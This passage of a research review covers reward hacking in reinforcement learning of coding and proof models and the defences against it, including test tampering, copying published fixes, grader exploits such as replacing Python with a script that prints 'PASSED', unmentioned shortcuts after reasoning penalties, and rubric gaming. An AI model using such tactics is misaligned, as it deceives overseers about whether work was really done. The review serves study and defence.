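| Searching the project's history | 21.1% | 56.6% |
| Tampering with the tests' expected results | 3.7% | 47.3% |
| Tampering with the software that runs the tests | 8.3% | 41.5% |
| Fitting the code to the visible tests | 30.0% | 51.6% |
| Adapting the patch to the evaluator | 8.8% | 56.4% |
| Looking up a fix elsewhere | 7.0% | 61.7% |
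| Retrieving an existing solution | 4.3% | 72.3% |

Five of the seven behaviours were associated with below-average pass rates. Looking up a fix was associated with a slightly above-average rate, and retrieving a solution with a rate 12 points above average. Training that rewards passes should therefore discourage those five behaviours and encourage the other two, though retrieving a solution was also among the rarest behaviours.

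These are only weak associations. An agent may tamper with tests only after honest work has failed, so tampering may be a sign of a hard task rather than the cause of the failure. The table also pools different tasks, whereas GRPO compares attempts at the same task. If solutions were easiest to find for well-known, easy problems, retrieval would look more useful in the table than it was in training.

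Training can reward wrong work even when the agent isn't looking for a weakness in the check. *Auditing Reward Hackability in Code RL Training Environments* (Rajan, 2026) distinguishes how much wrong work the tests would accept from how much they have rewarded. To measure the first, Rajan asked Claude models to write patches that would pass the tests of 49 SWE-bench Verified tasks without solving the issue. The models saw the tests that had to start passing and part of the real fix. Rajan then used differential testing to compare each passing patch with the developers' fix, and counted a task as hackable if the two behaved differently.

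Given the same instructions, Claude Sonnet 4 succeeded on 22.4% of the tasks and Claude Sonnet 5.5 succeeded on an average of 57.8% over three runs. The share of tasks that someone can hack therefore depends on both the tests and the attacker. Both figures include harmless differences. The rates were 8.2% and 21.8% when counting only differences on inputs that the issue described. Without the excerpt from the real fix, Sonnet 5.5's overall rate fell to 32.0%, partly because it often wrote the correct fix when asked for a wrong one.

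Rajan examined the published data behind SWE-agent-LM-32B, an open coding model, to measure what tests had rewarded. The model's developers had trained it on 5,016 attempts that passed their tests. Among 873 patches that differed from the reference fix, 19.4% gave a different result from it on a case the issue described. An AI reviewer judged 6.9% wrong and the rest of that 19.4% harmless or unclear. Two further AI reviews gave a range of 6.4% to 10.5%. In two other collections of training data, the shares judged wrong were 5.4% and 2.3%.

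Some of the wrong patches checked for the test's inputs and handled them as special cases. Others contained ordinary mistakes, such as a missing security check in a login service, but both kinds receive the same reward. No person labelled any of these cases, so the percentages depend on the AI reviewers' judgement. Rajan's sample also came from only 12 of the 123 projects in the first data set.

Wrong answers that pass the check can matter even when they make up a small share of the data, because training on passes reinforces whatever helps an attempt pass. Training will spread repeatable shortcuts that pass more reliably than genuine attempts, but not random mistakes that happen to pass, since those have no advantage over correct work.

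In *ImpossibleBench*, Zhong, Raghunathan and Carlini (2025) measured how readily models take shortcuts when honest work cannot pass the tests. They took tasks from SWE-bench and from LiveCodeBench, a set of shorter programming problems, and altered the tests to contradict the written description. In some tasks they changed one expected result, for example requiring a function to return 3 when the description said 2. In others they added a test that contradicted an existing one. They told the models to follow the description and to stop and report any faulty tests. A model that passes has therefore broken its instructions, so no human or AI judge has to interpret its behaviour.

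GPT-5 passed 76% of the SWE-bench tasks with one altered result and 54% of those with contradictory tests. It passed only 2.9% of the LiveCodeBench tasks with one altered result. Zhong and colleagues found four kinds of shortcut, including editing the tests despite instructions not to and writing code that handled the tested inputs as special cases. Claude models mostly edited the tests, while OpenAI's models used a wider range of methods.

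More capable models generally cheated more often, but within the Claude family, the newer Opus 4.1 and Sonnet 4 cheated less than the older Sonnet 3.7. When the models could submit several times and see which tests had failed, their cheating rate on the contradictory SWE-bench tasks rose from 33% to 38%, and their average pass rate on the ordinary ones rose from 80% to 83%.

These rates do not predict how often the same models cheat on ordinary tasks, which they can also pass by solving the task. The agents could read and edit the tests, which SWE-bench does not normally allow. Because Zhong and colleagues tested finished models, they could not show whether training on tests had taught the models to cheat.

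In *Hack-Verifiable Environments*, Roth, Samanta and colleagues (2026) had 12 models play 21 text games, such as Wordle and Battleship, that could be played without cheating. The models had access to files in which the researchers had planted opportunities to cheat. In one kind of game, for example, the files included the solution. Software automatically recorded whether a model used these opportunities. Models did so in 17.2% of sessions on average, ranging from 8.5% for GPT-5.4 to 28.5% for Grok 4.1 Fast.

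In separate experiments with five of the models, cheating became more common as the games became harder. That fits the stylised example, in which a shortcut helps most when honest attempts usually fail. In one of the games, three models that cheated once almost always cheated again in later rounds of the same session. Telling models that hacking was forbidden reduced it but did not stop it. Threatening to replace a model that lost had little effect, though Claude and Gemini models cheated somewhat less.

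### Learned hacking can spread

Anthropic's *Natural emergent misalignment from reward hacking in production RL* (MacDiarmid et al., November 2025) found that when a model learns to exploit faulty tests, the damage can extend beyond bad code. The researchers gave a model information about how to exploit tests, then trained it on real coding tasks from Anthropic's own training programme. The model learned to exploit the tests, as they had expected. It also began to misbehave in ways the training had never rewarded, including cooperating with malicious users and attempting sabotage while working as a coding agent. Rajan cites this result as a reason to find faulty tests before training begins.

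When the researchers told the model during training that exploiting the tests was acceptable in that setting, it still learned to exploit them but developed much less other misbehaviour. A likely explanation is that a model learns something general about breaking rules when it is rewarded for breaking one, but not when it has permission. If so, what a model learns from a shortcut depends on both the reward and what it has been told about the task.

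The experiment shows that hacking can spread in this way, but not that it usually does, because the researchers had supplied the information about exploits to make hacking likely. The improvement may be less complete than it looks. *Conditional misalignment* (2026) argues that common interventions can hide this kind of misbehaviour so that it appears only in certain contexts, which ordinary tests may not include.

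### Penalising the words instead of the act

Models that reason in writing often mention a shortcut before they take it, which gives developers a chance to notice. Developers could then penalise a model in training whenever its reasoning mentions one. Google's *Gemini 4 Argon* (2026), a safety report on the model of that name, estimates the effect of such a penalty from an existing small training run that was not part of any product.

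*Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (2026) quotes the results. Over the course of training, terms related to hacking became 61% less frequent in the model's reasoning, while features of its solutions associated with hacking became 26% more frequent. The share of shortcuts that the model took without mentioning them rose from 11.2% to 36.4%. If the solution features are a fair guide to the number of shortcuts, the number of unmentioned shortcuts roughly quadrupled.

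The penalty was a second imperfect check. A model can avoid the penalty by giving up shortcuts or by no longer writing about them, but only the second option keeps the reward for passing the first check. In a comparable run where the training process had no access to the reasoning, the model kept mentioning shortcuts about as often as before, so the penalty, rather than training in general, probably caused the drop in mentions.

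One small run cannot show how large the effect would be in a leading model. But even a modest effect would matter to a developer who relies on reading the model's reasoning. In this run, a count of open mentions of hacking would have suggested that hacking had fallen by more than half, when it had probably increased.

### Is reward hacking a fixable fault?

Hacking can also look like an ordinary engineering mistake that can be fixed, such as a bad test, unnecessary access for the agent or poorly worded instructions. The best evidence for this view comes from *ImpossibleBench*. On the LiveCodeBench tasks with contradictory tests, GPT-5 cheated 92% of the time under the loosest instructions, which asked it to follow the description and pass all the tests, but 1% of the time under the strictest, which told it to stop and explain if a test was wrong. The wording made no significant difference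 to scores on the original tasks. Since a few sentences of instruction nearly eliminated the cheating, it does not look like an unavoidable result of optimisation.

The finding that newer Claude models cheated less also supports this, as do Roth and colleagues' figures to some extent. OpenAI's o3 read the planted solutions in 29.1% of sessions, while the later GPT-5.4 never did. The Qwen team's table also suggests that developers can remove the advantage of many shortcuts by closing known leaks, and the team had considerable success discouraging the others by monitoring its agents.

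Wrong work may also do less harm in training than the stylised example suggests. Rajan cites an experiment on simple programming tasks in which training with leaky tests instead of sound ones made a difference of only 0.20 points on held-out problems. On DeepSWE, a newer benchmark, Rajan's procedure confirmed only 12 of 1,344 passing patches from leading models as wrong, though the true number could be higher. Another audit of DeepSWE, which examined different attempts and used a looser standard of proof, rejected 43.5% of those that had passed.

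Each of these remedies has worked less well on other tasks or with other models. The strict instructions cut GPT-5's cheating on short problems to 1%, but on the contradictory SWE-bench tasks, which resemble real work much more closely, they cut it only from 66% to 54%. With the same instructions, o3 still cheated on 33% of the short problems. GPT-5.4 left the planted solutions alone but exploited planted bugs in 28% of sessions, not much less than o3's 35%.

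The two views partly answer different questions. Developers can clearly fix a particular fault once they know about it, but hacking is fixable in general only if they can find and repair weaknesses faster than better models discover new ones. Rajan's results suggest how hard that could be, since the newer of two attacking models hacked more than twice as many of the same 49 tasks as the older one. Hacking can also persist after extensive repairs. The developers of SWE-bench Pro V2 spent 404 engineer-hours repairing or retiring 480 of the original 731 tasks. Rajan then had Claude Sonnet 5.5 attempt each of 100 sampled tasks twice, once before seeing the tests and once after, and it hacked 23 of them.

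## Can stronger tests and formal proofs close the gap?

The repairs to SWE-bench Pro left many weak tests in place, partly because most of the work went into other faults. *SWE-Bench Pro V2* (Dan, Da and colleagues, 2026) groups by main fault the 480 tasks that engineers repaired or discarded. The grading software or its environment was at fault in 247 tasks, and the tests required something the instructions never stated in 141. Only 34 had tests that left part of the change unchecked or checked the wrong details. The engineers did not write new tests, so they discarded 33 of these tasks and added one assertion to the other.

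These faults need different remedies. Clearer instructions stop tests from rejecting correct work, but they don't help the tests catch wrong work. More tests can do that, as long as the agent can't read the answers or change the grader. A formal proof can cover every input, but only for requirements that somebody has written down.

### Matching the tests to the instructions

One SWE-bench Pro task comes from vuls, a program that scans for security holes. The instructions told the agent to fall back on a folder's name. Two agents did so and returned "Sample.app", but the hidden test required "Sample". The engineers added a statement that the program removes the ".app" ending.

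A second engineer, who had seen neither the original task nor the reference solution, checked each such edit by writing a solution from the new instructions. The edit stayed only if that solution passed the hidden tests. A pass is good evidence that the instructions contain what a solver needs, but a developer could not afford this skilled work for hundreds of thousands of training tasks.

*The Verification Horizon* describes a filter that needs fewer resources. An AI agent explores each task's code, reads the tests, and judges whether the instructions are clear and whether the tests match them. The Qwen team compared the agent's verdicts with human labels using the F1 score, which combines how often its positive verdicts are right with how many of the actual positives it finds. When the agent could consult the developers' fix, it scored 91% on clarity but only 81% on whether the tests matched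 the instructions. The team also found that the tasks its model never solved included many more faulty ones than the rest, so a developer who relies on solve rates alone may mistake a broken task for a hard one. Training on the filtered tasks improved results on two benchmarks but made little difference on SWE-bench Verified.

In *Arctic-SWE*, Liu, Wang and colleagues (2026) used an AI judge that ran experiments as well as reading the tasks. They started with 17,861 tasks whose tests failed on the old code and passed on the developers' fix. The judge wrote plausible wrong patches and ran them through the grader used in training. In 5,351 tasks (30%), a wrong patch based on the issue alone earned the full reward. In 1,233 others, the tests required behaviour that the issue didn't mention, and the judge rewrote the issue to include it. After all the checks, 7,500 tasks remained.

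They then trained a small Qwen model on these tasks and, in a separate run, on 7,500 tasks that the judge had rejected, drawn from the same sources in the same proportions. The model trained on the accepted tasks scored higher on SWE-bench Verified at all five points where they compared the two.

### Tests aimed at wrong solutions

Filtering discards many good problems because their tests are bad. The alternative is to write new tests that reject the wrong solutions models actually produce. Ruan, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *EvolveCoder*, did this in three rounds for about 21,600 programming problems. Their method works roughly like this:

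1. Eight models write eight solutions each, and the pipeline runs all 64 on the current tests.
2. The pipeline sets aside tests that nearly every solution passes, because they distinguish very little.
3. A language model sees five varied solutions with their results and writes tests for cases they may have missed.
4. The language model also sees five solutions that the current tests can hardly tell apart, and writes tests that at least one passes and at least one fails.
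5. The pipeline discards tests that fewer than 10% of the solutions pass, because such tests are probably wrong.

The average problem went from about 11 tests to 35, and the share of solutions that passed fell from 43.8% to 31.2%.

Ruan and colleagues acknowledge that a lower pass rate doesn't show that the new tests are right. The last step judges tests by agreement among the solutions, so if 95% of the solutions are based on the same misreading of the problem, the pipeline will throw out the correct test that exposes the mistake and may keep a wrong test that agrees with them. Training on the new data still raised a small Qwen model's scores by an average of 4.2 points on four benchmarks. Training on the original tests would have produced some of that gain, but each extra round of test writing also helped.

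*Code-A1* (2026) makes this contest part of the training. One model writes code, and a second model reads the code and is rewarded for writing tests that expose defects. As the first model improves, the tests get harder.

A pipeline can catch many bad tests by running each new one on a solution known to be correct. Rajan found that 65 of 105 AI-written tests that gave a clear result (61.9%) failed on the developers' own fix, because of mistakes such as a wrong import path or an assertion that contradicted the documented behaviour. An AI judge was not a reliable substitute for running the tests. It reported that new tests had repaired seven of eight hackable tasks, but running them confirmed only one repair.

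Rajan later required every new test to pass on the correct fix and fail on the wrong patch. Under that rule, AI-written tests caught 290 of 324 wrong patches that Rajan had found in one model's training data. Such a test can still reject a correct fix that differs from the one used to check it.

In a second *Arctic-SWE* experiment, Liu and colleagues measured how much stronger tests help in training. They strengthened the tests for 4,889 tasks that had rewarded a wrong patch, then trained one model with the old tests and another with the new ones on the same tasks. The model trained with the new tests scored 59.1% on SWE-bench Verified after 200 training steps, while the other never got above 55.5% in 350 steps. The model trained with the old tests had seemed to be learning faster. By step 250, it had passed all eight attempts on 40.9% of the training tasks, compared with 29.0% for the other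 model. Since the tasks were identical, much of that lead must have come from wrong patches that the old tests accepted.

That effect is far larger than the 0.20-point effect in the experiment Rajan cites, which used simple programming tasks. One likely reason is that every task in this comparison was known to accept a plausible wrong patch, so an ordinary training set should gain less. Most of the *Arctic-SWE* comparisons also use only one training run per condition.

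### Protecting the answers and the grader

Even an excellent test suite fails if the agent can read the answers or change the grader. Du and colleagues recorded how often such things happened in their training system before they added safeguards:

| Fault | Rate before the safeguard | Safeguard |
|---|---|---|
| The agent reads the project's history | 4.6% to 20.5% | Hide the history until grading |
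| The agent downloads the published fix | 1.9% | Use a firewall that the agent cannot change |
| The agent edits the test files | 2.4% to 19.4% | Withhold the tests until grading and undo any edits |
| The grader applies the developers' fix itself | 2.5% | Remove the affected tasks |

In the last case the agent has done nothing wrong, but its attempt passes no matter what it wrote. Training on such a task rewards work regardless of quality. Du and colleagues note that their safeguards address the faults they observed but don't guarantee protection against others.

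Dan and colleagues found that one leading model had copied published solutions from GitHub on 351 of the SWE-bench Pro tasks it solved. With GitHub blocked, it solved only 237 of those tasks. The original grader also ran in the same container, or isolated workspace, that the agent had just used. In a demonstration, a scripted agent received full marks without changing any source code by replacing the Python program with a script that printed "PASSED". The new version applies the agent's patch to a clean copy of the project and runs the tests there.

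Zeng and colleagues attacked their own graders while building Multi-step SWE. In one attack, a background process overwrote the file that held the score. In a task about speeding up encryption code, a program appeared to achieve a 194-fold speedup by storing its answers and returning them for repeated inputs, compared with 38-fold for the reference solution. The researchers then changed the inputs on every timed call. They turned each successful attack into a new check, then tested the check against both the attack and the reference solution.

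They also hid most of the graded cases and varied those that were already public. The official tests for the Ethereum blockchain, for example, are public, so an agent could store the expected results. The grader also runs versions with changed account balances and limits. To keep the tests consistent with the instructions, the researchers took both from the same outside source wherever they could, such as the published standard for a programming language.

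### Watching how the agent works

Developers can block a shortcut in advance only if they have thought of it. *The Verification Horizon* therefore adds a monitor that records the agent's commands, network use and edits, and penalises attempts that match a list of suspicious patterns, such as opening the original pull request. An AI reviewer periodically inspects recent attempts during training and adds any new shortcut that recurs to the list.

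The results are averages over three versions of SWE-bench:

| Share of all attempts | Without the monitor | With the monitor |
|---|---|---|
| Passed with suspicious behaviour | 28.57% | 0.56% |
| Passed without suspicious behaviour | 40.22% | 60.53% |
| Passed in total | 68.79% | 61.09% |

This comparison is between runs with and without the monitor, although the paper's introduction credits the task filter and the monitor together. The total pass rate fell by nearly eight points with the monitor, so a developer who looked only at the test results would have concluded that monitoring made the model worse.

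A pass counts as clean here if it did not trigger the monitor, which also supplied the penalties in training. A model can avoid those penalties by giving up shortcuts or by finding ones the monitor does not recognise, much as the model in the small training run from Google's *Gemini 4 Argon* report came to mention its shortcuts less often. Actions are harder to disguise than words, and a 20-point rise in clean passes would be hard to produce by evasion alone. Still, an independent review of those passes would be stronger evidence that the model gave up shortcuts.

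### Must every fixed reward fail?

The Qwen team judges verifiers by three criteria:

- *Scalability* is whether the verifier can give verdicts cheaply enough for training.
- *Faithfulness* is how much of the user's intent the verdicts reflect.
- *Robustness* is whether the verdicts stay reliable on unusual attempts and when a model is being trained to satisfy them.

In the team's view, most verifiers have only two of three properties: scalability, faithfulness to the intent, and robustness. Tests are scalable and fairly robust, but cover little of the intent. AI judges are scalable and cover more of it, but a model can learn to exploit them. Human experts are faithful and robust, but too slow and expensive for training.

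The paper concludes that no fixed reward function can remain effective as models improve. Rajan's attacks support this for test suites, because the newer Claude model hacked more than twice as many of the same tasks as the older one. The monitoring experiment gives it only limited support, because it compares a regularly updated monitor with no monitor. The team would have needed a third run, with a monitor that never changed, to show that the updates were necessary.

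Some rewards don't need a new check as models improve. To check whether two numbers are factors of a third, a program multiplies them, and no model will ever get wrong factors past that check. Once a model always passes, the developer needs larger numbers to factor but can keep the same check.

Many real graders fall somewhere between a test suite and multiplication. Rajan had an AI agent spend up to an hour per task trying to fool graders of scientific results, such as fitted measurements and reconstructed maps. The agent failed on all 61 tasks it finished, but a grader that withstands such an attack can still be wrong. When Rajan corrupted correct results in known ways, 5 of 40 graders accepted some of them. One checked only the number of rows and the smallest value in each table, and gave full marks even after Rajan replaced other entries with "not a number".

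Qwen's claim is most plausible for checks that leave out part of the goal, because a more capable model can find more ways to pass the check without meeting the goal. The obvious response is to specify the whole goal and require a proof that the work meets it.

### How a proof checker works

In Lean, every statement is a *type*, a description of a kind of object, and a proof of the statement is an object of that type. For example, a proof that "A and B" implies "B and A" is a function that takes a pair, a proof of A and a proof of B, and returns them in the opposite order. Lean's kernel computes the type of the function's result and compares it with the statement. If you forget to swap the items, the types don't match and the kernel rejects the proof.

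A long proof is a very large object of the same sort. Each part must be an axiom, a definition, a result the kernel has already accepted, or an application of one of a few fixed rules. A human referee might accept a step justified only by "it is easy to see that", but the kernel would reject it.

People and AI models usually give Lean short commands, which other parts of the software turn into these proof objects. Because the kernel checks the finished object, a mistake in a command or in the software that interprets it can't get a false step accepted. This is why mathematicians can rely on a proof from a model they don't trust without reading the proof themselves.

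People who rely on a formal proof still have to run the check properly. Trail of Bits' *A “proof” of Fermat’s Last Theorem that fits the margin* (2026), a post from a software security company, presents a very short "proof" that Lean displayed as correct. It exploits a bug in a function that cuts a piece out of a text. For a piece at an extremely distant position, the function's mathematical definition gives an empty text, but its compiled version returned the whole text. Combining the two results proves that an empty text equals a non-empty one, and any statement follows from that contradiction, including Fermat's Last Theorem.

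The "proof" used an option that tells Lean to trust compiled code, so the kernel was not at fault. Lean reports this trust as an extra axiom when a user asks what a proof depends on. Rajan found a more direct trick, in which a custom command switched off the kernel's check and a benchmark's grader still accepted the Lean proof. Anyone who uses Lean as a grader therefore has to run the kernel outside the model's control and inspect the list of axioms.

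### The sorting program that returns nothing

Suppose you want a program that sorts a list of numbers, and you specify that for any two positions *i* < *j* in the output, the number at *i* must not exceed the number at *j*. A program that always returns an empty list meets this specification, because an empty list has no two positions to compare. The kernel will correctly accept a proof that this program meets the specification.

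The specification forgot to require that the output contain the same items as the input. It takes some care to add this. For the input [3, 1, 3], whose correct output is [1, 3, 3], here is what different additions would still allow:

| Added requirement | A wrong output that still qualifies |
|---|---|
| None | [] |
| The output is as long as the input | [0, 0, 0] |
| The output is as long as the input and contains the same values | [1, 1, 3] |
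| Every value appears exactly as often as in the input | None |

With the last requirement, only one output is possible for each input, so a program with an accepted proof must sort every list correctly. It could still be far too slow, because the specification sets no limit on running time. If the program sorts people by age instead of sorting plain numbers, the user may also want those of the same age to stay in their original order, which this specification would not ensure.

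A formal proof rules out errors on untested inputs, but not errors from missing requirements. A single test, checking that [3, 1, 2] becomes [1, 2, 3], would have caught the program that returns nothing, so it makes sense to keep some tests even for a program that has a proof.

### Three large proofs of 2026

Missing requirements are less of a problem in mathematics, because the statement of a theorem is usually much shorter than its proof. Fermat's Last Theorem, an extreme case, states that no positive integers *a*, *b* and *c* satisfy *a*ⁿ + *b*ⁿ = *c*ⁿ for any integer *n* greater than 2. Andrew Wiles's 1995 proof took 129 pages.

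In August 2026, dozens of Claude agents wrote a Lean proof of Fermat's Last Theorem in 11 days. The proof is 13 million lines long and uses 29,500 intermediate theorems, according to Anthropic's *Formalizing Fermat's Last Theorem*. In a technical account of the project, Anthropic writes that people sometimes commented on priorities but wrote only one line of Lean, the statement of the goal.

To trust the result, a reader has to check only that line, the definitions behind it (whole numbers, addition and powers) and the axioms. A comparison program confirmed that the statement matched the one already in Mathlib, Lean's main library of mathematics, and the proof used only Lean's three standard axioms. If an agent had defined an elliptic curve wrongly, some intermediate theorem might not mean what its name suggests, but the final statement would still be true because it doesn't mention elliptic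 curves. A mathematician who wants to reuse an intermediate theorem would have to check its definitions as well.

The classification of finite simple groups needs more checking. Finite groups describe symmetry, and the simple ones are the building blocks of all the others. The theorem states that every finite simple group either belongs to one of several infinite families or is one of 26 exceptions. According to Scientific American, the human proof runs to 10,000 to 15,000 pages by more than 100 authors. In October 2026, the company Axiom Math announced a machine-checked version in *Formalizing the Enormous Theorem*. Dozens of AI agents, directed by its staff, had completed it in 24 days. They also found errors in the published arguments, most of them minor.

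The statement depends on correct definitions of every family and sporadic group. Seven years earlier, van Doorn (2019) had written such a statement in Lean, without a proof, in *Formal Abstract of the CFSG*. He defined most of the sporadic groups by giving generators and the equations they satisfy. Leaving out a group would make the theorem false, so no valid proof could exist. But if one definition were so loose that it covered every finite simple group, the theorem would be trivial to prove and the kernel would accept the proof.

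The third result, VP ≠ VNP, was new. The problem had been open since the late 1970s. On November 23, 2026, Anthropic and then OpenAI released AI-written proofs, both with Lean versions, as the computer scientist Scott Aaronson reports in his post *I've been drinking wine in my kitchen* (2026). The theorem is about the permanent of a matrix, which is like the determinant but with every term added. The theorem is that the number of additions and multiplications needed to compute the permanent grows faster than any polynomial in the size of the matrix.

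Mathematicians had already accepted human proofs of Fermat's theorem and the classification. Here they had none, so confidence in the result depended more on the machine check and the formal definitions. If the definition of a calculation had accidentally excluded negative numbers, and with them subtraction, the kernel would still have accepted a proof, but of a much weaker theorem that mathematicians had known since the 1980s.

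### Programs that come with proofs

Most software has no agreed statement of what it should do, so someone has to write one. In languages such as Dafny and Verus, a programmer can attach a *precondition* to a function, which says what must be true of the input, and a *postcondition*, which says what must then be true of the output. A solver tries to prove that the code meets them. If it can't, the programmer or an AI model adds hints, such as a fact that stays true each time a loop repeats. *Automating Formal Verification with Reinforcement Learning and Recursive Inference* (2026) notes that in Verus these annotations do not appear in the compiled program, so they don't slow it down.

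Benchmarks of this kind of work, such as VERINA and Vericoding, differ in how much the model has to write. *P³* (2026) compares several of them:

| Benchmark | What the model receives | What the model writes |
|---|---|---|
| DafnyBench | Specification and program | Proof |
| Vericoding (12,504 specifications), AlgoVeri | Specification | Program and proof |
| VERINA, CLEVER | Description in ordinary language | Specification, program and proof |

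Models are now good at the first kind of task. *AxDafny* (Breen, Letson and colleagues, 2026) reports a system that verified 725 of DafnyBench's 782 programs (92.7%), 6.5 percentage points above the best earlier result.

If the model also writes the specification, a verifier's approval may mean very little. Vempaty, Sompalle and colleagues (2026), in *Verified but Vacuous*, used Claude Opus 4.7 to reproduce a published system that writes programs in Dafny. Dafny accepted 99.1% of the reproduced system's solutions to HumanEval problems. But 94.7% of the accepted solutions had no postcondition, so Dafny had proved only properties such as that the program would finish. Only 1.9% had a postcondition that referred to a property defined in the separate specification, and the remaining 3.4% had other postconditions that may or may not have been useful.

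The model had followed its instructions. The example in its prompt had no postcondition, only sample results that Dafny assumes rather than proves. The 99.1% figure is misleading only if someone reads it as the share of programs proved correct.

Vempaty and colleagues also built a system that rejects any program whose postcondition doesn't refer to the specification. Even so, 11.5% of its verified programs on one set of problems and 14.8% on another failed hidden tests. If the tests and the software tools were sound, the proofs were valid but the specifications did not match what the user wanted. Most attempts did not produce a verified program at all. On the second set, 7.8% of attempts succeeded from start to finish, compared with a previous published best of 5.5%, for GPT-5.5, though under different conditions.

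Testing a specification can reveal that it is too weak. The benchmark VeriContest turns the postcondition into a small program and checks whether it accepts correct outputs and rejects incorrect ones. An empty output for the input [3, 1, 2] would expose the faulty sorting specification. As with other testing, somebody has to think of an incorrect output that the specification accepts.

*Self-Spec Verifiable Code Generation* (2026) takes a similar precaution with 400 problems in C, Java, Rust and Python. Its score combines whether the verifier accepts the program with how fully the specification covers the requirements. The paper's own system, which repairs rejected programs, improved this score but still often failed when the specification was inadequate.

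A proof can also be about the wrong program. Lean can't directly check a program written in Rust, for instance, so it must first be translated into Lean. *AutoSpec* (2026) warns that a language model may change the program's meaning while translating it, and uses a mechanical translator instead.

Who writes the specification matters especially in training. If people fix it in advance, the proof checker is an unusually robust reward, because a program that violates the specification earns nothing. But if the model writes its own specification and is rewarded whenever the verifier accepts the result, the easiest way to earn more reward is to write a weaker specification. For example, if the specification requires only that the output be in order, a sorting program that always returns an empty list would earn full reward.

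## Can models be trained this way where no automatic check exists?

A full specification for sorting takes only a few lines, but nobody can write down everything that makes a story good, a web page pleasant to use or a research plan worth carrying out. To train models on such work, developers replace the verifier with a judgment, usually from another language model and sometimes from users or later events. Each of these substitutes introduces errors that an answer key doesn't.

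### From a list of criteria to one reward

The simplest substitute is a language model that grades each answer from 1 to 10. In *Rubrics as Rewards*, Gunjal, Wang and colleagues (2025) tried to make such grades more precise with *rubrics*, lists of criteria for each question. A language model reads a reference answer, writes 7 to 20 criteria, and labels each as essential, important, optional or a pitfall to avoid. A second model, the judge, decides which criteria an answer meets.

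Suppose someone asks whether their father, who takes the blood thinner warfarin, can take ibuprofen for a headache. A short rubric, with the paper's weights, might be:

| Criterion | Label | Weight |
|---|---|---|
| Warns that the combination raises the risk of bleeding | Essential | 1.0 |
| Suggests a safer painkiller or a call to a pharmacist | Important | 0.7 |
| Explains in plain words why the drugs interact | Optional | 0.3 |
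| Avoids advising him to stop the warfarin | Pitfall | 0.9 |

The reward is the weight of the criteria an answer meets divided by the weight of all the criteria, which here is 2.9. An answer that gives the warning and doesn't advise him to stop the warfarin earns 1.9/2.9, or 0.66. If it also suggests a safer painkiller, it earns 0.90. Even "I don't know" earns 0.31, because it doesn't advise him to stop the warfarin. Training then proceeds as in RLVR, which is equivalent to using a rubric with a single criterion.

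Gunjal and colleagues trained a small Qwen model on medical and science questions. Compared with training on plain 1-to-10 grades, their best method raised scores by up to 31% on HealthBench, a set of clinical conversations with rubrics written by doctors, and by 7% on multiple-choice science questions. The science gain is more reliable because those answers were checked against an answer key, while GPT-4o-mini both supplied the training rewards and graded HealthBench.

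Much of the benefit came from the reference answers. In a separate comparison on 1,000 HealthBench prompts, a model trained on plain grades scored 23.9%. Showing the judge a reference answer raised the score to 31.7%, and turning the reference answer into a rubric raised it to 35.9%. Rubrics written without a reference answer gave 32.0%. So an expert or a stronger model still had to answer each question first.

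### Meeting the criteria without the quality

A judge model can give an answer credit for a criterion the answer doesn't meet. Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, trained a model with GPT-4o-mini as the judge. Every 25 steps, three leading models rechecked the criteria the model had newly earned credit for. On medical questions, all three rejected 39% of these credits at the first check and 65% by the end of training. With a stronger judge, the share stayed between 15% and 21%. The most common mistake was giving credit for a two-part criterion when the answer met only one part.

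A stronger judge can't make up for what the rubric leaves out. In the medical run with the stronger judge, the three leading models chose the trained model's answers on 85.8% of prompts when they used the rubric. Without the rubric, they chose the original model's answers on 78.4%. On seven-point scales, the trained model's answers became more complete (+1.07), but also less accurate (−0.85), less relevant (−1.10) and much less concise (−2.91).

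The likely cause is that 90.2% of the rubrics' weight rewarded answers for containing something, and only 8.6% went to checking that claims were true or that something was absent. People can list the facts an answer should mention, but not every way it could mislead or ramble, so adding material nearly always raises the score. HealthBench's rubrics also put most of their weight (76.1%) on content, so some of the gain that Gunjal and colleagues measured may also reflect fuller answers. The three reference judges are models too, and may miss the same problems as the judges they checked.

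A rubric can also reward a false claim. *ImpossibleRubrics* (Qin, Xie et al., 2026) uses questions that the supplied evidence cannot answer. One asks for a single probability that the drug ivermectin prevents certain COVID-19 outcomes, but the evidence includes no trials of prevention. A Claude Sonnet model wrote a rubric that gave full credit on one criterion for "0.0%", as if the lack of trials meant the drug had no effect. An answer written to exploit the rubric scored 100 out of 100, while an honest answer scored 36.

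The researchers counted a rubric as exploited if a dishonest answer scored at least as well as an honest one. Across 150 tasks, 8% to 26% of rubrics were exploited, depending on which of eleven models wrote them. On 45 harder tasks, chosen because at least two of three rubric writers had already failed on them, the range was 36% to 98%. Rubrics based on an explicit statement of what the evidence supports withstood all 45 attacks, so good rubrics were possible for these tasks.

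These rates are weak evidence about ordinary rubrics, because the tasks are traps and the attacker could read the rubric. They also depend on which judge decides what counts as dishonest. When Qin and colleagues had three models assess the same 45 attacks, they counted 33%, 67% and 76% as successful.

Researchers have proposed several fixes. *RubricArmor* (2026) corrects faulty rubrics before training begins. *Rubric Dropout* (2026) leaves out some criteria at random in each training step, so the list the model trains against keeps changing.

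### Judges that reward confidence and length

Judges without rubrics are also easy to mislead. *More Convincing, Not More Correct* (Zhou, 2026) showed this with school arithmetic, with answers checked against a key that the judge never saw. A small Qwen model answered without writing out its reasoning, judged its own answers, and learned to favour the ones it had accepted. Training raised the share it accepted from 72% to 94%, but the share that was correct stayed at about 20%. The wrong answers had become more convincing, and a panel of three judges from different companies still unanimously accepted 55% of them.

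The wrong answers that fooled Zhou's judge were shorter than before, so judges don't always favour longer answers. But if a judge's scores depend on length at all, training will push answers towards the length that scores better. In *Unlocking the Critic* (2026), answers became 35% shorter when the researchers left a judge's length bias uncorrected, and 34% longer under the strongest correction. The paper attributes both changes to the model exploiting the reward, since changing an answer's length doesn't in itself make it more correct.

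*Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training* (Liu, Yu and colleagues, 2026) compared judges that reason before grading with judges that grade immediately. Models quickly learned to game the judges that graded immediately. A small Llama model trained against a reasoning judge reached a win rate of about 90% over Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash on a creative writing benchmark. It had learned a kind of answer that misled the judge used in training, the larger model that had taught that judge, and the benchmark's own judge into overrating its writing. A high rank on a benchmark graded by a model is therefore weak evidence of quality, especially for a model trained against a similar judge.

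### Models that criticise their own proofs

A judge of mathematical proofs can point to the step that fails, and others can then check that step. Shao, Luo and colleagues (2025) used this in *DeepSeekMath-V2* to train a model to write proofs in ordinary mathematical language, which neither an answer key nor Lean can grade.

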